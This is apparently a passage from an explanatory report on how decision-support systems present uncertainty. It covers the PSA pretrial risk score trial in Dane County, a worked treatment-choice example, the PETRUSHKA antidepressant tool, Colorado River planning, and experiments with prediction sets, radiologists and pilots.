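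The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations together, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). Their choices usually reflect local law, resources and values. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says they have to choose before they know how local people with each score behave. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, about 90% of people with the lowest scores succeeded on release, but the rate elsewhere is unknown at first. Without local probabilities, officials can't calculate a threshold from the cost formula. The guide tells them to choose what they would typically want for people with each score, and to revise the matrix when they have results.

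The foundation's advice on the matrix has also changed. Early versions, called the Decision Making Framework, could recommend detention or money bail. In 2018 the foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures, replaced them with a matrix for people whom a judge has already decided to release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against including detention or money bail in any matrix, and against colouring high scores red. With no change to the scoring formula, a person with the same scores could therefore be recommended for money bail under an old matrix and for release with monthly check-ins under a new one.

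### The trial in Dane County

Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing there, a court commissioner either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or sets cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number ended in an even digit. Commissioners were free to ignore the printout, which showed the scores and supporting facts as well as the recommendation.

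*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the lab's final results. The PSA modestly changed commissioners' decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the PSA and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

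Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where people with different missed-court scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, for example, a small cash bail.

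Whether the PSA made decisions more accurate is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) works around this by using the randomisation. For example, two random groups of 1,000 people might each include about 750 who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Giving any of these people cash bail is a false alarm. If commissioners give signature bonds to 600 of them in one group and 590 in the other, the second group has about ten more false alarms, even though nobody can identify them. Misses can be observed directly, because they are people who got a signature bond and committed a new crime.

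The latest analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, and the researchers call it an illustration of their method. Access to the PSA did not significantly improve the commissioners' accuracy. Following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed alone. For new crimes, the data favour commissioners alone over the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At a ratio of 1.78, cash bail is justified only if the probability of a new crime exceeds 64% (1.78/2.78). Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not shown to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

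The ratio depends on which outcome matters. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues put it at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. They also looked for the cases in which commissioners should see the PSA. When the outcome was a new crime, the best rule they found would show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point.

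Without waiting for any of these results, the county announced that it would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Whether acting would help

The finding that bail may have changed so few outcomes exposes an assumption in the threshold formula. Refusing a loan certainly prevents a default on that loan, but setting bail may not prevent a crime. If p₀ is the probability of harm without an intervention, p₁ the probability with it, M the cost of the harm and K the cost of intervening, a court should intervene only if

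(p₀ − p₁) × M > K

A risk score estimates only p₀, the probability of a new crime without bail. One defendant might have a 40% probability without bail and 38% with it, while another has 20% without and 5% with it. The score ranks the first defendant higher, although bail would reduce the probability by only 2 percentage points for the first defendant and by 15 for the second.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that account for both probabilities. It divides people into those who would not reoffend with or without bail, those whom bail would stop from reoffending, those whom bail would cause to reoffend, and those who would reoffend regardless. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so to estimate the size of each group, the researchers must assume that they know everything that influenced the judge. This assumption is plausible in their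 data from a PSA trial in Utah, where judges decided from written files that the researchers also obtained. The paper presents a way to evaluate such decisions, and the researchers have not built a triage score for courts to use.

The effect of a recommendation also depends on where a court uses it. In Dane County, when commissioners working without the PSA decided differently from what it recommended, the recommendation was usually harsher than their decision. In Utah, the PSA recommended release but judges set cash bail in 52.7% of all cases when they could not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they could.

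## When confidence, robustness and risk favour different options

Even when a system calculates confidence, robustness and risk correctly, each measure can favour a different option. The invented example below is small enough to check by hand.

A patient has condition X, Y or Z, and a model puts their probabilities at 60%, 30% and 10%. His doctor can give him treatment A, B or C. Each treatment's benefit depends on the condition and is scored from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (full recovery).

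| Treatment | If X (60%) | If Y (30%) | If Z (10%) | Chance of being the best | Expected benefit | Largest regret | Average in worst 10% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0 | **60%** | **72** | 60 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 50 | 30% | 71 | **25** | 50 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 60 | 10% | 57 | 45 | **55** |

Treatment A has a 60% chance of being the best for this patient, because it is the best treatment for condition X and he has a 60% chance of having X. A also has the highest expected benefit (0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 72). B is never more than 25 points behind the best treatment, whereas A is 60 points behind if he has Z. C always gives a benefit of at least 55, so it does best in the worst 10% of outcomes.

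A small change in the probabilities would reverse A's lead over B in expected benefit. If the probability of X is 55% and that of Z is 15%, A's expected benefit falls to 67 and B's only to 69.75. Moving 1.4 percentage points from X to Z would put B ahead. If the 60% estimate for X came from the records of 1,000 similar patients, chance alone would typically make it wrong by about 1.5 points.

### What the doctor can ask

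Suppose the system recommends the treatment with the highest expected benefit, and the screen shows only "A". The doctor can check whether the patient is allergic to A or has already tried it, but she can't see that B scored within one point of A.

If the screen shows "A, 60%", the doctor can ask whether 60% is enough or whether she should order more tests. The figure is the chance that A is the best of the three treatments, but she might read it as the chance that A will work. It also doesn't show how much harm A could do, and would still be 60% if A killed every patient with condition Z.

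With a ranked list, "A, B, C", she can ask why B came second, and she knows what to try if the patient can't take A. But the list would look the same if B were 14 points behind A. The order depends on the measure used. Ranking by largest regret gives B, C, A, and ranking by the worst 10% of outcomes gives C, B, A.

With the whole table, she can check what happens if the patient has Z, and consider whether 10% is too low for someone with his travel history. She can also work out whether a test is worthwhile. If a test could show for certain whether he has Z, she would give him C if he does and A if he doesn't, for an expected benefit of 78 (0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 60). The test is therefore worth up to 6 points, which she can weigh against its cost and the delay.

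### A weighted score

One way to return to a single recommendation is to give each measure a weight and add up the results. The measures first need a common scale, and a simple method gives 1 to the best option on the list and 0 to the worst on each measure. The table does this for the chance of being the best (confidence), the largest regret (robustness) and the worst 10% of outcomes (risk).

| Treatment | Confidence | Robustness | Risk | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% |
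|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.91 | **0.77** | **0.62** |
| C | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Choosing the weights means judging how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, an extra 10 percentage points in the chance of being the best makes up for a loss of 33 points of benefit in the worst 10% of outcomes. Someone who chose those weights because confidence "matters most" might not accept that exchange if they saw it written out. A also loses points twice for its failure in condition Z, once under robustness and once under risk.

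The scale can affect the result as much as the weights do. Suppose the hospital stops offering C, which came last under the second set of weights. B now has the lowest confidence, so its confidence score drops from 0.40 to 0. A now wins by 0.60 to 0.40, although neither treatment has changed. Fixed scales only partly solve this, because an option's regret and its chance of being the best also depend on which other options are on the list.

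### Minimum standards and removal

A hospital could instead set a minimum standard and rank the treatments that pass by expected benefit. If it requires an average benefit of at least 40 in the worst 10% of outcomes, A fails and B ranks above C. If it requires 52, only C passes. If it requires more than 55, no treatment passes, so the system has to abstain or somebody has to lower the standard.

Someone has to choose the level of the standard and decide that nothing can make up for missing it. A treatment with an expected benefit of 90 would be rejected if it scored 39 in the worst 10%. But a doctor can explain the standard to a patient in one sentence, and the patient can disagree with it, which is much harder with a set of weights.

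A more limited method removes only options that are worse than some other option on every measure. A, B and C all remain, since each is best on at least one measure. Suppose a treatment D has benefits of 70, 65 and 45. B is better than D in all three conditions and on all four measures, so the system can drop D.

Removing options this way still involves a value judgement, because the result depends on which measures the designer included. Without the column for the worst 10% of outcomes, B would beat C on every remaining measure, so C would be removed and a very cautious patient would never hear of it. D might be the only treatment that the patient can take at home, which no column shows. Removing an option also makes sense only if the better one is available. If the hospital runs out of B, C is still the cautious choice, but D has a higher expected benefit (66 compared with 57). The system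 should therefore store the options it removes.

### Who should set the weights

Developers can estimate the benefit of a treatment, but they have no special knowledge of how much average benefit a particular patient would give up to avoid the worst outcome. That choice should be the patient's, with the doctor's help. A hospital has a better claim to set minimum standards, because those standards apply to all its patients and the hospital has to answer for them. For a town's water supply, the choice belongs to elected councillors or to officials who answer to them.

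Whoever decides should record the measures, scales and weights or standards, the reasons for them, and the options that the system removed. The record should also show how easily the recommendation would change. If all three treatments are on the list and the remaining weight is split equally between robustness and risk, A scores higher than B when confidence has more than about 61% of the weight. A reviewer who saw that the hospital had chosen 60% would know that the recommendation depended on that choice.

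### A tool for choosing antidepressants

PETRUSHKA, a web tool that helps patients and doctors choose an antidepressant, divides this choice between its developers and the patient. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool predicts, for each drug, the severity of the patient's symptoms after eight weeks, the probability that the patient stops taking the drug for any reason, and the probability of each of 30 side effects. To predict symptoms, the developers started with the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. They then used data from 130 clinical trials to estimate how other drugs compare with it.

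The tool combines the predictions into a score from 0 to 1. For its first version, the developers gave symptoms, stopping and side effects a third of the weight each. Patients can say which side effects they most want to avoid, and the software divides the side-effect third accordingly. A patient can therefore make weight gain count for more than nausea, but someone who would put up with almost anything to get better can't make recovery count for more than side effects as a whole.

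The screen shows the three drugs with the highest scores. For each drug, it shows the strength of the recommendation as up to five blue dots, and the predicted chances of five side effects as numbers and bars. The drug's name appears only after the patient and doctor have selected it. The doctor can rule out unsuitable drugs beforehand and sees predictions for all 30 side effects. The developers kept the full list off the patient's screen "to avoid information flooding".

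The side-effect figures let a patient ask why the top drug is more likely to cause insomnia than the second. The dots are less informative, because an effective drug with many side effects can get as many dots as a weaker drug with few. They also don't show how accurate the predictions are. The model's predictions for fluoxetine differed from the actual symptom scores by an average of 4.56 points on a 0–27 scale. Much of that error may not affect the ranking, since a mistake in the fluoxetine prediction shifts all the drugs' figures together. But errors in the comparisons between drugs could change the order.

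*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, by Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the PETRUSHKA tool with 540 patients in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The results, published in March 2026, are encouraging. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their drug, compared with 27% of those given usual care. After 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group's average depression score was also lower, at 7.1 compared with 9.2. However, the trial was not double-blind, and only 258 patients provided a depression score at 24 weeks. The trial also can't show whether patients benefited from seeing three options, because it compared the whole tool with usual care, and a version that printed only the top drug might have done just as well.

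### Does a full table only move the burden?

A doctor with ten minutes for each patient may not welcome a table of 21 figures instead of the single answer "A". If the treatment fails, the hospital can point out that she had all the information, although it gave her no time to use it. More information can also lead to worse choices. *Impact of uncertainty visualizations on multi-criteria decision-making* (Newendorp, 2024) reports an experiment in which people chose between products less accurately when charts showed uncertainty. Adding a recommendation to those charts improved their accuracy.

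The objection is a good reason not to hand over only a table, but a system that prints only "A" still contains the judgement that the table would have left to the doctor. Whoever told it to maximise expected benefit decided that one extra point on average outweighs 50 points for the one patient in ten who has Z. This spares the doctor the work of making that decision, but she also can't see that anyone made it.

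A hospital can reduce the burden by agreeing on a default rule in advance and showing the strongest reason to depart from it. For this patient, the screen might read: "A has the highest average benefit. B is 1 point lower on average but gives 50 instead of 0 if the patient has Z." The doctor could open the full table to check whether that was the right comparison. When one treatment leads on every measure, the screen may only need to show its name.

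Planners on the Colorado River had to simplify a far larger set of results. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages Lake Powell and Lake Mead, let the public test rules for running these two large reservoirs under more than 8,000 combinations of conditions. Its *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* had over 100 performance measures, according to a presentation from RiverWare, the software behind the tool. The Bureau offered help to anyone who found the tool overwhelming.

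For the final comparison, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) cut the measures to five and showed them separately for four levels of dryness. It draws each plan as a line across five scales, and two lines cross where one plan is better on one measure and worse on the next. In the driest futures, the Bureau's preferred plan keeps Lake Powell above a safety level in 62% of months, compared with 87% for the plan that protects it best. The preferred plan does slightly better for Lake Mead, which falls below its own safety level in 49% of months, compared with 56% under the other plan. The Bureau acknowledges that no set of rules can be the most robust at protecting the reservoirs, limiting cuts to water users and generating electricity all at once.

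The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) names the official who recommended the preferred plan, lists the alternatives and explains which factors mattered, such as the long drought and the failure of seven states to agree. It concludes that the plan "appropriately balances system tradeoffs", but gives no weights for the factors. A farmer in Arizona can therefore see how the plans compare, but not how much larger the cuts to water users would have had to be for the department to prefer a different plan.

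## How people decide with one recommendation or several

A doctor choosing between treatments A, B and C might see only the recommended treatment, a ranked list or a full table of figures. Researchers have tested similar displays on volunteers, and on a few professionals, to find out which lead to better decisions. Most of these experiments ask people to label photographs or short texts, because researchers can then check every answer.

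### Forecasts without a margin of error

In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota. Nate Silver describes the case in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a book about forecasting. The US National Weather Service had predicted that the river would rise to 49 feet, and the levees could hold back 51. Anyone who took the forecast as exact could expect the levees to hold with two feet to spare, but the river reached about 54 feet.

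Based on past forecasts, the margin of error was about nine feet in either direction, so Silver calculates that the levees had roughly a 35% chance of failing to hold the river. The forecasters gave the public only the single number, and later said they had feared that people would lose confidence in a forecast that showed uncertainty.

An experiment can test whether the forecasters' fear was justified, which one flood can't show because residents weren't given the margin of error. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked participants to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Some saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Others were also given the forecast's uncertainty, advice on whether to salt,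 or both.

Participants who saw the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. They salted the roads more often when it was worth the money and less often when it wasn't. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, but advice together with the uncertainty gave the best results.

A forecast temperature alone isn't enough to decide whether to salt a road. If salting costs €1,000 and an icy road costs €5,000, a manager should salt whenever the probability of ice is above 20%. A forecast low of 1°C could go with a 10% probability of ice, in which case the manager shouldn't salt, or a 40% probability, in which case they should. The participants had an easier task than most decision makers because they knew what each mistake would cost and made the same kind of decision repeatedly.

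### One recommendation or five

For the master's thesis *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users*, Subramanian (2021) asked 286 online participants to name the subject of 24 photographs. An image-recognition network published in 2012 supplied recommendations, some of which were wrong. Participants typed their own answers, so they could ignore the network. The table shows how often they gave the exact label and how confident they said they were.

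| What participants saw | Exact label | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 25% | 63% |
| One recommendation | 46% | 71% |
| One, with a bar for the network's confidence | 49% | 66% |
| Five in alphabetical order | 47% | 67% |
| Five, best first | 49% | 73% |
| Five, best first, with bars | 50% | 73% |

The first recommendation made by far the largest difference. With the alphabetical list excluded, participants given five recommendations were right 50% of the time and those given one were right 47% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference by the thesis's own standard. The gain was more certain when synonyms also counted as correct, with accuracy at 61% for five recommendations and 57% for one.

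The confidence bars had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants were less confident with one recommendation and a bar than with one recommendation alone. Subramanian suggests this may be because the bar can show doubt without offering an alternative. About a quarter of the participants failed at least one attention check, which may have made small differences between the displays harder to detect.

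*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which 201 online participants identified 19 plants and 13 animals. For each picture, participants first chose from six labels in random order, then chose again from the same labels with the network's top prediction listed first. On the second attempt, about half the participants also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each label.

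Accuracy rose from 36% on the first attempt to 54% on the second. Participants had the same six options both times, so extra options can't explain the improvement. It probably came from the ranking, the percentages and, to some extent, the chance to look again. On the second attempt, participants who saw percentages were right 57% of the time, and those who saw only the ranking were right 52% of the time. But someone who always picked the network's first label would have been right 59% of the time.

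The percentages helped mainly with plants, which most participants said they knew little about. Accuracy on plants was 53% with percentages and 46% without. For animals the figures were 63% and 59%, and the researchers found no significant effect.

With percentages, participants who said they knew a lot about animals became less sure of their answers, and those who said they knew little became more sure. Average confidence didn't rise. Both changes brought confidence closer to performance, because people who claimed to know more were more confident without reliably being more accurate. Since participants rated their own knowledge, the result may not apply to trained biologists.

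The two experiments differed in more than whether they showed numbers or bars. Participants typed their answers in one and picked from a list in the other, and the second experiment used only plants and animals. These differences could also explain why the numbers worked and the bars didn't.

### Fixed lists and prediction sets

Unlike a list that always has five options, a conformal prediction set gets longer when the model is less certain, so its length indicates how hard the case is. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps people make decisions.

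The researchers recruited 450 online participants for three tasks. In one, people had 0.22 seconds to look at an object photographed from an awkward angle before picking one of 20 names for it. In another, they chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they sorted a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence into one of 20 types, such as athlete or company.

Each task had three groups of 50 people. One group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely labels, and one saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the three-label list and the conformal set so that they contained the right answer about equally often. They told participants that rate but didn't show them the model's ranking or probabilities. Participants could choose any label, including one the model had left out.

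| Task | Model's first choice is right | Average labels in a set | Set contains the right answer | Advantage of sets over lists of three (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 94% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 92% | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 98% | 0.7 |

The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread within a group. People with conformal sets did significantly better than people with lists of three in every task. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists of three. Lists of three were significantly better than no help in two tasks, but not in the object task.

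The list of three contained the right emotion for about 94% of comments, but participants picked the right one for only 55%. For roughly four comments in ten, they chose a wrong emotion even though the right one was on the list.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. A list of three labels always includes at least two wrong answers, even when the model gives one label a probability close to 1, and some people pick a wrong one. When Cresswell and colleagues used a version of the method that produced slightly larger sets for the emotion task (2.8 labels on average), accuracy dropped to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one label.

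The sets didn't consistently save time. Participants with sets were clearly faster at sorting names, but on the emotion task the group without help was fastest. Reading a list takes effort, which can cancel out the time saved by having fewer answers to consider.

Participants chose a label from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, very close to the rate at which the sets contained the right answer. Those given lists of three chose from the list slightly more often than its stated reliability justified, at least for objects and emotions. Because these rates are averages, the close match doesn't show that participants knew when to trust a set. Someone who rejects 8% of sets may be rejecting ones that contain the right answer. As Hullman and colleagues later pointed out, a set doesn't specify how someone should use it, and these rates don't show how participants used theirs.

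People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people with no help on objects the model was poor at recognising, including batteries, buckets and blankets. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Participants could not tell from the 94% average for objects that the sets were weaker for buckets.

On emotions and names, the model's first choice was more accurate than the people it assisted, whichever display they saw. People with the model's help were more accurate than its first choice only on objects.

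### Distorted photographs and very long sets

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes a harder test, in which people had to choose among 1,000 possible labels. The 600 online participants saw no prediction, the model's first choice with its probability, its ten most likely labels with probabilities, or a conformal set. Each person labelled 16 photographs and earned a bonus of 25 cents for every correct answer. The researchers distorted half of the 80 test photographs with blur, snow or frost effects that made the model less accurate.

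The best display depended on the photograph. For easy photographs, conformal sets did no better than the other predictions and sometimes did worse. They did best for the distorted photographs, especially when the set was small.

The lists themselves help to explain this. The table shows the hard photographs, where the displays differed most.

| Hard photographs | First choice is right | Ten labels contain the right one | Set contains the right one | Average labels in the set |
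|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, smaller sets | 40% | 100% | 90% | 8 |
| Normal, larger sets | 50% | 90% | 90% | 52 |
| Distorted, smaller sets | 0% | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Distorted, larger sets | 10% | 20% | 90% | 91 |

For the distorted photographs with larger sets, a person who relied on the ten most likely labels usually did not have the correct one among them. The conformal set nearly always included the correct label, but along with about 90 others. Each row covers only ten photographs, so one photograph changes a figure by ten percentage points.

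Conformal sets also lose their guarantee when new photographs differ from the calibration photographs, as distorted ones do. In this experiment the sets contained the right label about as often for distorted photographs as for normal ones, but the researchers say the rate was typically around 80% in other selections of distorted images, below the 95% they had aimed for. A hospital that installed a new scanner therefore couldn't assume that its sets would contain the right label as often as intended.

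In an earlier experiment, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) found that prediction sets helped people overall but could become too large to be useful. They propose passing some cases to a person without a set, which makes the remaining sets smaller. Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar's team picked the test images by hand to bring out the differences, so the sets' guarantee no longer applied to those images.

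Even a fairly short set can mislead if it includes unlikely answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class, but often also included classes the experts considered unlikely. A doctor may waste time ruling these out, or start to doubt a diagnosis that was clear. The comparison didn't involve doctors using the sets, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

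### Should people be able to leave the set?

In all these experiments, participants could reject the model's suggestions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when participants can't. They asked 2,751 online workers to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs, chairs and trucks. One group could choose only labels in the prediction set. The other group also had an "Other" button to pick any category.

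Workers who had to choose from the set were more accurate across all the settings a designer would seriously consider, from small sets to large ones. Workers on their own were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 85% of the time.

Giving people less freedom can make them more accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a worker labelling 1,000 photographs is given a set of suggested answers for each, and the set contains the right answer for 950 of them. If she has to choose from the set, she will get the other 50 wrong, however obvious the right answers are. If she can go outside it, she might get 20 of those 50 right. But she might also go outside it for 30 photographs that she would otherwise have got right, and so make ten more mistakes overall than if she had to choose from the set.

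The researchers offer a similar explanation for their results. When workers could choose a label outside the set, they were rarely right about photographs whose correct label was missing from it, and more often wrong about photographs whose correct label was in it. But these wrong answers seem to include cases where workers chose the wrong label from within the set, a mistake workers in either group could have made. The direct comparison of accuracy is therefore better evidence than the explanation.

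The restriction also has a theoretical justification. If people must choose from the set, the designer knows how often the system will force them into a mistake, because this is the share of sets that lack the right answer. The designer can then balance that share against the size of the sets. If people can choose an option outside the set, the result also depends on how well they judge when to do so, which the designer can't control.

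But the restriction also defeats much of the purpose of having an overseer, because she can't overrule the system by choosing a label outside the set. If the set contains only one label, she has nothing to decide. She may have the best evidence that the system is wrong, such as a patient's account of a recent trip abroad, but be unable to act on it.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) give an example that shows the conflict clearly, though they use it for a different purpose. Suppose a patient has condition 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The patient's doctor often confuses condition 1 with the other two but never confuses 2 with 3.

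A conformal set adds conditions in order of probability, so in the example it can contain only condition 1, conditions 1 and 2, or all three. Of these sets, the doctor does best with all three and is right 49% of the time. If the system shows only conditions 2 and 3, she is right 60% of the time, because she can always tell those two apart. So the set with the highest average accuracy leaves out the most likely condition, and a doctor who must choose from it will misdiagnose every patient who has that condition.

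De Toni and colleagues use the example to show that conformal sets don't always lead to the most accurate human decisions. They prove that finding the best set is computationally very hard in general, and propose a faster method that did better than conformal sets in simulations. Their method also assumes that people have to choose from the set, which a patient with condition 1 would have good reason to object to.

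Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that professionals already accept some limits of this kind, as when an aircraft's systems prevent a pilot from taking certain actions. The comparison supports restrictions where designers know in advance which actions are dangerous. But a prediction set removes an answer because a classifier rates it unlikely in that case, and the classifier may be wrong.

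Restricting people to the options in a model's set is most dangerous when conditions change. If a new camera lowers the share of sets that contain the right answer from 95% to 75%, people who must choose from the sets will be wrong at least 25% of the time. People who can choose an answer outside the set may catch some of the errors, and their doing so would alert the organisation to the problem. The experiment couldn't measure this advantage because its calibration and test photographs came from the same source.

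An organisation could let people choose an option outside the set but ask them for a reason or a second opinion. This might prevent some careless choices while still allowing the necessary ones. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because the workers with the "Other" button had no such step. The participants were online workers looking at everyday objects, although the researchers call them "experts", and the paper recommends further tests with professionals such as doctors.

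### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's probabilities did not consistently do so, even though the AI performed about as well as human experts.

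The researchers found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's probability with their own assessment. They gave the probability too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Often it isn't independent, because the AI's probability and the radiologist's assessment may both be based on the same shadow on the X-ray.

Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before anyone looks at the image, and a shadow on it leads both the radiologist and the AI to say 60%. If the two opinions were independent, their odds of 1.5 to 1 would multiply to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. But both rest on the same shadow, so the AI's estimate adds no information and the probability is still 60%.

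Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The AI's uncertainty would then be more useful for sorting cases, as in Chow's rule, than as advice to radiologists. No doctor would check the cases given to the AI, so the hospital would need another way to find errors in them.

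Differences in expertise may help explain why radiologists underuse algorithms while other people show automation bias. According to the earlier research that Subramanian and colleagues review, experts tend to give algorithms too little weight, while people who know little about a subject tend to give them too much. One study they cite, on decision support in medicine, suggests that information about uncertainty can even increase overreliance. The court commissioners in Dane County, whose decisions changed only modestly when they saw risk scores, behaved more like the radiologists.

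Different readers might therefore need different explanations of the percentages. A trainee needs to know when the system tends to be wrong, while an experienced doctor may need evidence of when it tends to be right and she tends to be wrong.

### Too much choice

In *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, Ward (2023) reviews research on how the amount of choice affects decisions. He finds that more information and choice make people more confident but can also make decisions harder, less satisfying and worse. He criticises designers who assume that an AI system should offer people more courses of action because it can process more information than a person can.

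In the experiment with 24 photographs, people with five ranked recommendations were the most confident, but they were only slightly more accurate than people with one. Extra confidence without a similar gain in accuracy is a particular problem for oversight, because a confident person has less reason to ask for help.

Ward reports that familiarity with the options reduces the harm, and that difficult, complex or laborious decisions increase it. A cardiologist, for example, can probably compare five heart drugs more easily than a junior doctor can. The effect of difficulty is a problem for designers, because difficult decisions are also the ones where a model is most likely to have several plausible answers.

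In experiments with prediction sets, Cresswell and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when sets were larger. The group without any help also did worse on the same examples, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of the examples. The drop alone therefore does not show that long lists harm people.

The experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez deals with this better, because different workers saw the same photograph with sets of different sizes. Among photographs of similar difficulty, workers were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right answer, unless the photographs were very easy. But a shorter list that contains the right answer would help even someone who never felt overloaded, because a person who guesses has a 50% chance of being right with two options and a 10% chance with ten. The result therefore doesn't prove that long lists overload people.

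A supporter of longer lists could reply that a short list is safe only if it includes the right answer, as the distorted photographs showed. The designer has to balance the risk of leaving out the right answer against the risk of overloading people. An overloaded person may overlook the right option, but people can find an option the system has removed only if they already know to look for it.

In Newendorp's experiment with charts of uncertainty, adding a recommendation reduced the burden of deciding without removing the options. In the road-salting experiment, advice was most useful when it was shown with the uncertainty. These results favour a screen that recommends one option and shows how uncertain it is.

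### Help before the decision

Some researchers argue that the number of recommendations is the wrong thing to adjust. Whether a system shows one option or five, they say, it has already made most of the decision, and the person can only reason backwards from its answer. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested an alternative with 32 professional pilots.

The pilots had to handle diversions, in which a flight can't land at its planned destination and the crew has to choose another airport. The researchers compared two systems. One recommended an airport, and the other gave "continuous support" throughout the decision process. Such support might, for example, point out worsening weather or a short runway while the pilot is still deciding.

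Continuous support helped pilots reason forwards from the situation to a decision and think more about matters the system didn't cover. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. However, this forward reasoning could be disrupted. In their comments, pilots valued help with gathering information quickly more than being told where to land.

This study of 32 pilots is one of the few experiments in which professionals did a realistic version of their own job, and they wanted a kind of help that none of the photograph experiments offered. But 32 pilots are too few to establish whether continuous support prevents serious mistakes, which are rare. Diversions also suit this kind of help because a pilot can follow the weather for an hour before choosing an airport, whereas a loan officer often first sees an application after the software has scored it.

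The bank's software could still show the officer the woman's income, debts and irregular shifts first, ask for his view, and only then reveal its three loan options. The participants who identified plants and animals worked in roughly this order. Their average confidence rose from 43% to 57% after they saw the network's ranking. But those who had been more confident than others before seeing it mostly remained more confident afterwards, and Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that people held on to their first judgement. Judging first may protect people from automation bias, but it may also make them slow to accept a good correction.

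### Who benefits from several options

Several options are most useful to someone who has information the model was not given. The second bank's officer may have learned that the woman's employer is about to offer her a permanent contract, and he can use that to choose between a larger and a smaller loan. An online worker looking at a blurred photograph has no such information. If the model is also better at the task than the person, extra options mainly make it easier for the person to choose wrongly.

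People also need several options when the best choice depends on their own preferences. A patient choosing between two antidepressants may care more about sleep than about weight, and a single recommendation would make that trade-off for him. The photograph experiments can't measure this benefit, because every picture had one correct label. An experiment that scores only accuracy therefore tends to underestimate the value of choice in medicine, lending and public planning.

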